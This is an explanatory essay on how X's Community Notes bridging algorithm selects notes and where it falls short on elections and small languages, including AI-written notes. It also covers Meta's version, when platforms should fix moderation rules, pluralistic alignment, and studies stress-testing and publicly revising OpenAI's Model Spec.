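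### Separating approval from shared opinions

The software records "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and tries to predict every rating with the formula

r̂(u, n) = μ + i(u) + i(n) + f(u) · f(n)

Here r̂(u, n) is the predicted rating that user u gives note n, and μ is a baseline for all ratings. The rater intercept i(u) is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The two factors, f(u) and f(n), are positions on a line. Their product raises the prediction if the rater and the note are on the same side of zero and lowers it if they are on opposite sides. The software looks for the positions that best explain the ratings, without being told who is left-wing or right-wing, so people who rate the same notes alike end up close together.

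The remaining term, the note intercept i(n), determines whether a note appears. When only the left likes a note, a position on the left explains both the good and the bad ratings, so the intercept can stay low. A note that both sides like needs a high intercept, because no position can explain its ratings. Moving it towards one side lowers the predicted ratings from the other.

Suppose left-wing raters are at +1 and right-wing raters are at −1, all raters have average leniency (i(u) = 0), and μ is 0.35. Two invented notes receive these ratings.

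| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing raters who found it helpful | 81 of 90 | 17 of 20 |
| Right-wing raters who found it helpful | 1 of 10 | 15 of 20 |
| All raters who found it helpful | 82 of 100 (82%) | 32 of 40 (80%) |
| Note factor | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Note intercept | 0.15 | 0.45 |

For note A, the predictions must be 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right. Their average is 0.5, so the intercept is 0.5 − μ, or 0.15. For note B, the predictions are 0.85 and 0.75, so the intercept is 0.45. In the version that Wojcik and colleagues published, a note appears if its intercept is at least 0.40. Note B therefore appears and note A does not, although A has 50 more helpful votes and a slightly higher share of them. The software rejects a note as unhelpful if its intercept is −0.08 or below, and labels notes between the two thresholds "needs more ratings". Note A would keep that label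 despite having 100 ratings.

The current software has further requirements, including a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5 and a minimum surplus of helpful ratings (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026, *Two Fault Lines*).

If only one side has rated a note, the ratings can't show whether the other side would like it too. The software handles this by adding penalties to its prediction errors and making the total as small as possible:

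Loss = Σ (r − r̂)² + 0.15 · (sum of squared intercepts, including μ) + 0.03 · (sum of squared factors)

Because the penalty on intercepts is five times as heavy as the penalty on factors, the software attributes approval to shared opinions wherever it can. Suppose ten left-wing raters call a third note helpful, and nobody on the right has rated it. Their ratings are 0.65 above the baseline. With the raters' positions held fixed, the fit with the lowest penalty has a factor of about 0.54 and an intercept of about 0.11. A thousand more approving votes from the left would leave the intercept at 0.11, and only approval from the right could raise it much.

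### Effects on readers

Wojcik and colleagues tested the method on Twitter users who were not contributors. In December 2021, people who saw notes chosen by the new method were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the reduction was 22%. The 41% figure probably overstates the effect, because the team used this survey to choose between several algorithms. In a new survey in April 2022, the reduction for the new method was 26%.

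Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, compared with close to half of Republicans. But Republicans rated the new method's notes about ten percentage points more helpful than those of the simpler methods, while Democrats rated them three points more helpful.

Notes also reduce sharing. When Twitter randomly showed notes to some users and hid them from others, those who saw them were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites two later studies with larger effects. One found 46% fewer reposts after a note was attached, and the other found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at X's parent company, but other researchers carried out the two studies.

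A note cannot undo the sharing that happened before it appeared. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, found that half of the notes shown in early 2025 appeared more than 15 hours and 17 minutes after the post. If a post gets 80 reposts before its note and would have got another 20 afterwards, cutting the later reposts by 46% prevents about nine of the 100.

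### Most notes stay hidden

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti analysed all the notes that X had released by March 2025, about 1.9 million. Of those that called a post misleading, 11.97% appeared and raters rejected 2.81%. The other 85.22% never received enough ratings from people with different views to be either shown or rejected. Users can also request a note, but only 17.1% of posts with at least five requests received one.

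Some notes are displayed and then withdrawn as more ratings arrive. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that this happened to 30.2% of displayed notes, and more often to notes on posts about health or politics. Some withdrawals may be justified, for example if later raters spot an error. But Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace community notes* describes a case that looks like sabotage. The account Shadow of Ezra asked the more than 160,000 subscribers to its Telegram channel to rate down a note that refuted its claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine. About a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another.

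Bridging makes it hard for one side to raise a note's intercept, as the thousand extra votes showed, but easier to lower it. If 20 more right-wing raters called note B unhelpful, right-wing approval would fall to 15 of 40 and the intercept to about 0.26, well below the threshold. X has some protection against this. The 2022 version of the software ignored people with fewer than ten ratings and those whose early ratings matched a note's provisional result less than 66% of the time.

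### Scams are easier than elections

People on both sides want to know about scams, so notes about them appear relatively often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 39% of notes reporting scams, fraud or impersonation appeared. Notes about elections appeared much less often, and in all four countries their rate was lower than that of notes in general over the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes that appeared | All notes that appeared |
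|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

Wojcik and colleagues anticipated that the system might fail to show good notes on contentious subjects and, in an extreme case, might work only on trivial ones. But they reported that the pilot had produced high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics. The later figures are compatible with that, since some election notes do appear, but they show that the system helps less on such topics.

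The table can't show how many of the hidden notes deserved to appear. Election notes may include more partisan attacks, which the rule is meant to stop. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 71.2% of notes fell on the same side of the main line as their author, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Accurate notes can also fail to appear. In June 2026 a false rumour spread on X that Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 votes. DiResta reports in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that users wrote about fifty notes to correct it. None appeared, because the raters could not agree. Anybody could look up the number in dispute, so a lack of agreement doesn't show that a question is a matter of values or that the evidence is unclear. The software has no way to tell a factual dispute like this one from those other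 kinds.

Before the American midterm elections that November, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, looked for notes on posts containing false claims about the vote. According to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), 93.1% of the posts had none. The remaining 6.9% matches the 2024 figure in the table only by coincidence, because NewsGuard counted false posts while Bouchaud and Ramaciotti counted notes, and one post can attract fifty notes.

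### More than one way to be opponents

Twitter developed the system with American users, whose politics fits fairly well on a line from left to right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether such a line also fits politics in other countries. They estimated users' politics from the members of parliament those users followed, and compared the estimates with the positions that the Community Notes formula gives to notes and raters. In all 13 countries they examined, including Japan, Brazil, Israel and Poland, the formula's positions reflected the main political divide.

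But people with similar left-right politics can still disagree about other things, such as whether to believe a public health agency. Andreou and Sirivianos used 212.9 million ratings to look for a second line along which raters differ. They interpret it as trust in institutions, because notes on COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine had the most extreme positions on it. They had no survey data on what raters trust, and they concede that part of the second line may reflect region or language.

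The evidence that some second line exists is stronger. Adding a line helps a model fit the ratings it was built on, even if the line only captures noise, so Andreou and Sirivianos tested the models on ratings they had held back. One line reduced the typical error from 0.377 to 0.309, a second reduced it to 0.290, and a third only to 0.289. They also estimated raters' positions without using any notes on COVID-19 or Ukraine. Positions on the second line still helped predict how the same people rated notes on those two topics, so the line didn't just reflect those topics.

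The second line of division also matters for which notes X shows. Andreou and Sirivianos looked at notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right. Of these, X showed 71.5% of the notes that divided raters least along the second line, compared with 11.7% of the notes that divided them most.

Adding the second line to the formula would not by itself cause these notes to appear, because their intercepts were low with either one line or two. X would have to decide which opponents need to agree. If a note needed support from both sides of both lines, even fewer would appear. If agreement across either line were enough, more would appear, including notes that people who distrust health agencies strongly reject. The rule "show a note when opponents agree" therefore has several versions, and the ratings don't determine which one X should use.

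Wojcik and colleagues had good reason to use one line, because with only 124,241 usable ratings, a second risked fitting chance patterns. Adding it reduced the error on held-back ratings only from 0.076 to 0.073. They expected to add more lines as the number of contributors grew. X still gives the same reason for using one line in its documentation, although it now has well over a thousand times as many ratings.

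### Languages with few raters

A smaller share of notes appears in some languages, mainly because fewer people rate them. Andreou and Sirivianos found that 7.76% of notes in Greek script appeared, compared with 10.85% of all notes. The median number of ratings was 19 for Greek notes and 37 for all notes. Adjusting for the number of ratings raised the Greek figure to 11.68%, slightly above the overall rate.

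Not every language other than English had a low rate. Notes in Portuguese, French and Turkish appeared 13% to 14% of the time. After the adjustment, only Hindi, at 9.29%, was still below the overall rate among the ten language groups studied. These figures are approximate because the researchers identified languages by their scripts and accents, and so counted many Spanish notes as Portuguese.

The small number of notes is a bigger problem than the share that appears. Only 1,921 of the 2.33 million notes were in Greek script, and 149 of them appeared. Lowering the threshold for small languages would show more notes, but Andreou and Sirivianos warn that a coordinated group can take over the ratings most easily in a small, close-knit community. They recommend recruiting more raters and, where there are still too few, using fact-checkers who don't depend on bridging.

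### Notes written by AI

In September 2025 X began letting AI systems propose notes, though people still do all the rating that decides whether a note appears. Miller and colleagues report that a year later the number of notes appearing each day had risen by 86%. This compares two dates, so other changes on X may have contributed, but in June 2026 a single AI system run by X, the Community Writer, wrote 52% of the notes that appeared.

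The Community Writer first predicts which posts are likely to end up with a visible note. Versions of X's AI model Grok then research these posts and draft notes, and other models discard drafts that raters probably wouldn't accept. Once raters can see a note, another model checks the first ratings and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to be accepted. X designed these steps to save raters' time, and the Community Writer produced 52% of visible notes using only 22% of all ratings.

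Human writers still matter, since 30% of posts with a visible note had only human-written notes. Another 42% had only AI-written notes. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw the AI's note and felt no need to write another, but some of those posts might never have interested a human writer.

X also limits how many notes an AI system may submit, using a hit rate:

hit rate = (notes shown − notes rejected) / (notes shown + notes rejected + notes undecided)

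Suppose 100 of a system's recent notes count towards its hit rate. Of these, 15 appeared, raters rejected 5, and 80 are undecided. Subtracting the rejected notes from those that appeared gives a hit rate of 10%, which allows the system 50 notes a day. At 20% it could submit 500. An undecided note counts only if it has at least ten ratings. A correct note on the Los Angeles rumour that drew plenty of ratings but no agreement would therefore lower the rate of the system that wrote it. An AI writer can submit more notes if it concentrates on scams and avoids elections.

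The Community Writer's first step probably has a similar effect, since it learns from which posts received visible notes in the past. X turns this step off for the few hundred posts a day that users ask about most, so those posts at least get a draft note. Writing more notes doesn't help much when the raters disagree, and NewsGuard found that most false election posts still had no note more than a year after AI writers started writing them.

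Outsiders can also run AI writers. Renée DiResta, who helped build the MySky feed, made one to check claims about the midterms. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) points out that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the system. These must follow the same submission rules as other AI writers, and raters can reject their notes. But X sets the threshold that notes must pass, and it now also writes about half of the notes that pass.

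### Meta's version

Meta announced its own version in March 2025 and has ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, contributors on Facebook, Instagram and Threads write notes of up to 500 characters with a link to a source. A note appears if people who have disagreed about earlier notes agree that it is helpful. A contributor's ratings count only after they have rated ten notes.

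As of September 2026, Meta's Community Notes feature was fully running only in the United States. Meta was signing up contributors in 16 Latin American countries, where it will keep its fact-checkers until it is confident that the notes work. Its detailed description of the rules includes no figures on how many notes appear, how quickly or on which topics, so the evidence from X is still the best guide to what Meta's users can expect.

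Adding a note to a post on Meta's platforms does not reduce how widely the post can spread. Meta still removes posts under its own rules, including misinformation likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, and the contributors who write notes have no vote on whether a post stays up.

### What happens when opponents do not agree

Community Notes avoids choosing between opponents by acting only where they agree. Most people can tolerate a correction that their own side has approved. ISD's *The trust consensus paradox*, an analysis of more than a year of data from X, concludes that people across the political spectrum trust the notes, but that the features that earn this trust also make the system less effective on polarising subjects. When opponents don't agree, the post stays up without a note, a default that X chose and no rater voted for.

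Leaving a post without a note can also affect what people believe. Andreou and Sirivianos cite an experiment in which warnings on some false headlines made false headlines without warnings seem more accurate. If readers learn to expect notes on false posts, they may take a missing note as a sign that a post is true. So as Community Notes gets better at flagging scams, the absence of notes on false posts about elections could become more misleading.

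The designers respond that showing a bad note is worse than missing a good one, because it damages users' trust and the company's reputation. Some evidence suggests that this caution keeps quality high. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 COVID-19 notes accurate. If the threshold were lowered to 0.10, the third note in the example above would appear with the approval of only ten left-wing raters. But X did not ask the raters how many good notes it should hide to avoid showing one bad note, which is a value judgement.

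The rule also requires a tolerable outcome when agreement fails. On Community Notes, the post appears without a note, which people are used to. A moderator deciding whether to remove a hateful post has no such neutral option, because leaving it up gives one side what it wants. A translator who has to write "he" or "she" must choose one even if opponents disagree about which is right.

Another objection is that raters are self-selected. The most active 10% supply 61.5% of the ratings, according to Andreou and Sirivianos, and 1% of the people allowed to write notes had written 31.2% of them by March 2025. Bridging makes self-selection less serious than it would be in an ordinary vote. In the worked example, ten right-wing raters had as much influence on note A as ninety left-wing ones. Also, in surveys by Wojcik and colleagues, Twitter users who weren't contributors mostly found the selected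 notes helpful.

That defence works only for views that some raters hold, because people whose views nobody in the pool shares can't be one of the sides that have to agree. The early version also narrowed the pool by dropping raters who too often disagreed with a note's provisional result and people who had written too many unhelpful notes. Together these filters removed about half of the raters. They get rid of careless people and saboteurs, but they can also exclude someone who is regularly in the minority for good reasons.

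X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can check whether the company follows its own rule. They can't do this with Meta's list of dangerous people, which is secret. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti rebuilt X's model from the published data, and so did Andreou and Sirivianos, whose intercepts almost perfectly separated the notes X had shown from those it had rejected. But X keeps only the latest release of the data online, and between June and July 2026 the number of usable ratings in it fell from 212.9 million to 55.7 million. As a result, nobody, including Andreou and Sirivianos, can still download the ratings needed to check their main results.

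## Whether to fix a rule before preferences are known

When Community Notes raters can't agree, X waits and leaves the post up without a note. El-Mhamdi and colleagues raise the possibility of waiting on a much larger scale, because choosing a specification for hate speech or news feeds may be premature if nobody knows how many people want each rule. Companies have mostly not waited. Jigsaw, Meta and X each picked a rule first and found out later, or never, whether the people subject to it wanted it.

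### Reasons to wait

A company that sets a rule before measuring people's preferences may guess wrong, and a wrong guess can be hard to undo once others build on it, as they did with Perspective's definition of toxicity. A good survey would solve this problem, but it isn't the only one.

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that words such as "safe" are vague in a way that mathematics alone cannot resolve. It illustrates this with an old puzzle about a heap of sand. If someone takes away one grain at a time, which grain's removal leaves something that is no longer a heap? Philosophers have given three kinds of answer, and the paper matches each to a way of designing AI systems.

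| View | Is there an exact boundary? | What designers who hold this view rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | Yes, but nobody knows where it is | Learning people's preferences from their behaviour |
| Ontic incomparabilism | No, and more knowledge would not supply one | Refusing systems that impose a boundary |
| Semantic indeterminism | Only where a community agrees to draw it | Checking that outcomes are fair across groups |

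An epistemicist about toxicity, who thinks it has a true boundary we don't yet know, would collect more clicks and ratings until they found it. Dobbe and colleagues object that people's behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, or can't be observed without surveillance. They doubt that refusal can lead to a better system without other kinds of feedback. With fairness checks, designers must still choose among many definitions of fairness.

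Dobbe and colleagues also distinguish normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the system has yet to learn it, from normative indeterminacy, where people have not formed a standard yet. A survey helps with uncertainty but not with indeterminacy, where people have to create a standard by arguing. They borrow the term "hard choice" from the philosopher Ruth Chang for cases where the choice matters a great deal, but neither option is better and the two are not equal.

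This supports waiting only in a limited sense. Dobbe and colleagues want developers to revisit the specification throughout a system's life and to give the people the system affects a way to dissent, by which they mean feedback that challenges the basis of an earlier agreement. They do not ask developers to stop building until everyone has finished deliberating. They call their framework conceptual, and moderators still have to make decisions about posts before the deliberation ends.

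Elkin-Koren and Perel (2023) worry in *Speech Contestation by Design* that automated rules can end the argument altogether. One of their examples is Manny Marotta, a history graduate who posts events from a hundred years ago as if they were news. In July 2021 he posted a report, with a photograph, that the Nazi party had elected Adolf Hitler as its leader. Instagram's software removed the post, and Instagram rejected his appeal. In court, Marotta could have argued for the post's educational value, and the judge would have had to give reasons. Another court might have decided differently, and voters who disliked the result could have pressed for a new law. The filter applied one trade-off that its designers had fixed in advance and that nobody outside the company could see.

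A filter can also entrench its own mistakes. If it classifies one post as illicit, it becomes more likely to remove similar posts, and those removals influence later decisions.

However, Elkin-Koren and Perel mainly criticize rules that a filter learns from labelled examples and that nobody has put into words. They contrast these with law, which starts from an explicit definition that people can dispute. They propose dividing a filter's functions and having other algorithms contest its decisions, a design modelled on the separation of powers and on trials with two opposing sides. Their argument therefore gives good reason not to hide an early choice inside a filter, but much less reason not to write a rule down and publish it.

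### A running system already follows some rule

Waiting until preferences are known is harder to defend because these systems keep operating in the meantime. A translation system writes "he" or "she" today, and X ranks posts by some set of weights whether or not anyone has asked its users about them. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in an earlier version of *Hard Choices*, quote the researcher Ben Green's remark that "to remain apolitical is itself a political stance", because it leaves existing arrangements in place.

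One example is Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower confidence threshold than the company recommends for such a sensitive use. The two sides had no common standard for how sure the software should be of a match. Any police force using Rekognition would still need a threshold, so in practice each user either chose one or followed Amazon's recommendation.

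If nobody writes the rule down, the developer makes the choice and other people have to work out what it was. OpenAI uses this argument to defend its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, first released in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a published target lets people tell whether a behaviour is "a bug or a feature". If the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the model would decide what to refuse, and the public would have no text to debate. OpenAI argues that even a more intelligent model would need a written spec, because intelligence doesn't determine which trade-offs between values to make.

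OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, since it writes the Model Spec and approves every change to it, but the reasoning is sound. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes a similar point about Constitutional AI, in which a developer trains a model on a list of written principles. The public can understand and debate those principles much more easily than the choices of hired annotators.

Writing a rule down also lets people audit it or appeal against it. The Oversight Board could assess Meta's ban on "shaheed" because Meta had a policy and explained it. The Board would have had far less to examine if moderators had simply removed the word out of habit.

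### Facebook's ban on calling COVID-19 man-made

Facebook, as Meta was then called, once adopted a rule early and dropped it within four months. *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a running announcement by Guy Rosen, the company's vice-president for integrity, records both decisions. On 8 February 2021, the company added several claims to the list that Facebook and Instagram would remove, including that COVID-19 "is man-made or manufactured", that vaccines do not work, that they cause autism, and that catching the disease is safer than vaccination. Rosen called these claims debunked and said the company had consulted the World Health Organization and other health bodies. Enforcement began immediately, and pages, groups or accounts that kept sharing the claims risked removal.

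On 26 May, 107 days later, Rosen announced that the company would no longer remove the claim that the virus was man-made. He cited "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and consultation with public health experts. The announcement did not lift the bans on the vaccine claims. Reuters' *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (2021) noted that the change came as President Joe Biden announced that he had ordered aides to find answers about the virus's origin.

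No investigation had shown that the virus was man-made, but the company now treated the question as open. For 107 days it had removed posts on one side of a dispute that the American government was about to investigate. Rosen's announcement doesn't say how many posts this affected. Fortune (2022) reported that Meta had removed 25 million pieces of COVID-19 content by July 2022, but that total also includes posts about masks, social distancing and many other topics.

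Facebook had a milder option for claims that were not on the list. If independent fact-checkers rated a claim false, the company labelled it and showed it to fewer people. According to Rosen, 95% of the time people who saw such a label did not go on to view the post. He gave no figure for similar posts without labels, so the label's effect is unclear. Still, a reader could click through a label to see the claim, and Facebook could remove the label if the evidence changed.

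The case is an imperfect guide to contested tasks because the dispute was about a fact. An inquiry might establish whether somebody made the virus, and the answer doesn't depend on what people prefer. We can't establish in the same way whether a platform should remove a hateful post. We can survey people to learn what they want, but they may want something else a year later.

But the ban also rested on a value judgement about how sure a company should be before it deletes a claim. People who agree about the evidence can still disagree about that, just as they disagree about hate speech. Publishing the list had the same advantage it would have for a rule about preferences. Critics could see exactly which claim Facebook had banned, and Facebook could take that claim off the list without changing the rest.

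The reversal is evidence that an early rule does not have to become permanent. Facebook controlled its own list and could change it in a day. Perspective's definition of toxicity was harder to replace because many others depended on it.

### Comparing a wrong guess with a delay

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much it matters whether a company can correct a rule. Suppose a platform has to decide whether to remove a certain kind of post. Users are split 60 to 40, but the platform doesn't know which side is larger. It thinks there is a 70% chance that most users want removal, and a survey to find out would take six months.

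The more popular rule leaves 40 people dissatisfied each month it is in force, and the less popular one leaves 60, which is 20 more. If moderators instead follow their own judgement and remove half the posts, each decision displeases 50 people on average, which is 10 more each month than under the more popular rule.

| What the platform does | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the posts now and corrects the rule after the survey if necessary | 0.3 × 20 × 6 | 36 |
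| Lets moderators decide case by case until the survey is done | 10 × 6 | 60 |
| Leaves all the posts up until the survey is done | 0.7 × 20 × 6 | 84 |
| Removes the posts now, but needs another 12 months to correct a wrong rule | 0.3 × 20 × 18 | 108 |

If the platform can correct its rule promptly, acting on its best guess has the lowest expected loss. The advantage disappears if a wrong rule would stay in force for four months after the survey, since the expected loss is then 0.3 × 20 × 10 = 60, the same as for deciding case by case. With a longer delay, the platform would do better to let moderators decide until the survey is done. Leaving the posts up while waiting amounts to adopting the rule that the platform considers less likely to be popular.

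The size of the majority doesn't change the order of the options, because a split of 90 to 10 makes every figure in the table four times as large. The accuracy of the platform's guess does matter. If the platform had no idea what people wanted, its guess would have a 50% chance of being right. The figure for acting now and correcting later would then be 60, no better than for case-by-case decisions.

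The calculation leaves out how strongly people feel, which mattered a great deal in the dispute over "shaheed". It also assumes that the survey settles the question, which the repeat-labelling experiments give reason to doubt. If some people have no stable preference, a platform that waits for a final answer could wait indefinitely.

### Broad standards and review dates

Adopting a standard instead of a rule leaves more to be decided later. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule that settles in advance how fast drivers may go, whereas the standard "drive at a speed that is safe in the conditions" leaves much of the decision to the driver and, after an accident, to a court. Similarly, a platform that bans "content likely to cause serious harm" has committed to an aim without deciding every case. Elkin-Koren and Perel value this openness in law, where courts can interpret the same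 words differently and the interpretations can coexist while people argue about them.

This openness is hard to preserve when software enforces the standard. Under American copyright law, infringement depends on whether two works are substantially similar, and a court can also excuse a use as fair. Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in videos, needs a measurable threshold for similarity. It flagged a video in which a panel of copyright experts explained how to compare songs for infringement, which Elkin-Koren and Perel consider an obvious case of fair use. They also cite YouTube's report that Content ID handled 99% of the copyright actions YouTube processed in the first half of 2021. The law still contains a standard, but in nearly all those actions the initial outcome depended on a threshold YouTube chose.

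A standard therefore stays open only if people can appeal to someone who will apply the standard itself and give reasons. Such appeals are expensive, and Elkin-Koren and Perel accept that platforms handle far too many posts for ordinary legal procedure. Standards are also harder to obey than rules. A driver can read a speed limit, but a user who wants to know whether a post is "likely to cause serious harm" has to guess how a moderator will see it.

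A review date lets the company adopt an exact rule now, which moderators can apply and users can read, while committing to reconsider it on a fixed day. In the invented example, this would shorten the time a wrong rule stays in force. A review date works best if the rule expires unless somebody makes a case for renewing it, because otherwise a busy company can let the date pass.

Rosen's February 2021 announcement promised further review as the pandemic evolved, but set no date. By July 2022, Fortune reported, Meta was asking whether it still needed to police COVID-19 posts so thoroughly. Life was returning to normal in many countries with high vaccination rates, but Meta noted that this was not true everywhere and wanted a policy that suited the full range of circumstances. A single worldwide review date would have had the same difficulty, since the rule might have been no longer needed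 in one country but still useful in another.

### Three ways to represent disagreement

Some researchers hope to avoid choosing one view by building the disagreement into the model. Wu and Bodhwani distinguish three aims in this work, with the example of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions and 20% want no change.

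- Overton pluralism covers the range of views. The model sets out all three positions.
- Steerable pluralism follows a chosen view. If told to give priority to people with limited mobility, the model argues consistently from that priority.
- Distributional pluralism matches a population's shares. Over many conversations, the model gives the three answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time.

A chatbot can do at least some of this. *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse* (2026) reproduces a request from OpenAI's public input data that people disagreed about strongly. A creationist parent wants help writing to their son's teacher to demand an end to lessons on Darwin's theory. The model could follow the parent's view and write the letter. It could also cover the range of views by adding how a biologist or the school would probably reply. Answering in proportion to how many people in a population hold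 each view would be odd even here, because whether the parent got a letter would depend on chance.

Covering the range of views can help a moderator see both sides, or help the platform explain the outcome to the person who wrote the post, but the moderator still has to decide whether to remove the post or leave it up.

Matching the population produces bad decisions. In the ten-country survey, 72.4% of respondents wanted the platform to remove the hateful post or suspend the account. A platform that did so at random 72.4% of the time would agree with a randomly chosen respondent only 60% of the time (0.724² + 0.276²), while one that always acted would agree 72.4% of the time. The random platform would also treat two people who posted identical words differently, without a reason it could give either of them. The shares are more useful for picking out close cases to send to a moderator.

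Only the steerable aim leads to a usable decision, and only after someone has chosen whose view to follow. Making that choice explicit, as jury learning also does, doesn't settle which view is right for a platform that has one rule for everybody.

Research on the three aims is also uneven. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both an aim and whose views counted. Some papers fitted several categories, and they recorded 18 uses of the distributional aim, 16 of the steerable aim and only four of the aim of covering the range of views. None of those four examined the range within a particular country or subgroup, so a developer who claims to cover the views of, say, Indian Muslims has little research to draw on.

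### How much a long specification leaves open

OpenAI's Model Spec combines exact rules with broad standards and worked examples. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, tested how far the spec determines what a model should do. They took 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations, paired them at random and had AI models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, without any caveats, that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs.

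Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and another model scored from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured either value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 requests, and most of the models disagreed on over 70,000.

Different companies have different policies, so those figures alone aren't evidence of a fault in any specification. A more telling test used five OpenAI models, all developed under the same Model Spec. Three AI models judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five answers failed on 1.1% of requests in a random sample, and on 5.1% of requests where the five models disagreed strongly. Zhang and colleagues reason that if five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that complies.

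They found some contradictions of this kind. For example, OpenAI's document tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also to withhold dangerous information. When a request could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm, helping may violate the second principle and refusing may violate the first.

In another case, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation of the principle that models should present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, noting that vaccines have become politically controversial. But the controversy doesn't weaken the medical evidence. The principle conflicts with the document's requirement of factual accuracy, and someone has to decide which comes first when a user asks for a one-sided case that the evidence contradicts.

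The judges often disagreed too. Pairs of them agreed on between 67.5% and 76.8% of 5,000 answers. Their agreement score was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One answer gave a parent a homeschooling science curriculum without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. OpenAI's o3 rated it compliant because everything in it was true. Claude Sonnet 4 rated it a violation of the factual accuracy requirement because it left out two well-established theories. Both models were given the same document, and two careful human readers could easily disagree in the same way.

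We can infer little about ordinary conversations from these percentages, because Zhang and colleagues built the requests to force a conflict. Bad training by OpenAI, rather than a fault in the text, could also explain five failures. The models are now old, and OpenAI reports that its newer ones comply better. But better compliance can't settle a case in which two principles require opposite things. A long specification narrows the disagreement and makes it easier to locate, but whoever applies it still has many choices to make.

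### Revising a specification after asking the public

In 2025 OpenAI followed the order that critics of waiting recommend: it already had a written specification, the Model Spec, and revised it after measuring what people wanted. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible answers to each request and explained their choices, without reading the Model Spec. An AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and OpenAI compared the two sets of rankings.

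People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and least on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% figure is based on pairs of answers, which OpenAI does not make clear, random ranking would have produced 50% agreement.

The 80% agreement may also overstate how well the document works. OpenAI notes that it had previously trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the text. Some of the agreement could therefore come from what the model had already learned about people's preferences. Given how often the judges in Zhang and colleagues' study disagreed, another ranking model might have produced a noticeably different figure.

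OpenAI then looked for changes that would bring the Model Spec closer to people's answers. A researcher drafted some proposals and AI models drafted others, and staff reviewed them. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the announcement, gives the wording of one change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content". The new text allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of party, politician or campaign, as long as it does not manipulate people by exploiting their particular characteristics.

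According to the same summary, OpenAI did not adopt two proposals that had considerable support. Many participants wanted models to write more political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI held back because of the risk of targeted political persuasion on a huge scale. A large share also wanted erotica for consenting adults, which OpenAI put off until it had better safeguards.

Those may be good reasons. Participants judged one answer at a time, and someone reading a single tailored leaflet can't see what effect a million of them would have. The decision still shows the limits of the exercise as a way of following public preferences, because OpenAI chose the requests, interpreted the answers, kept a veto and did not ask participants whether the new wording was what they had meant.

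Other attempts have had similar limits. In a 2023 project called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic let members of the public propose and vote on principles for a model. *Decentralising LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that Anthropic adopted only one of the principles the public chose in its later models, although the company acknowledged that the public's list overlapped little with its own. More broadly, the paper criticises developers for consulting people without giving them power over the final system.

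Giving the vote full effect would create a different problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that the principles most participants chose would then govern the model in every conversation, including those with people who voted against them.

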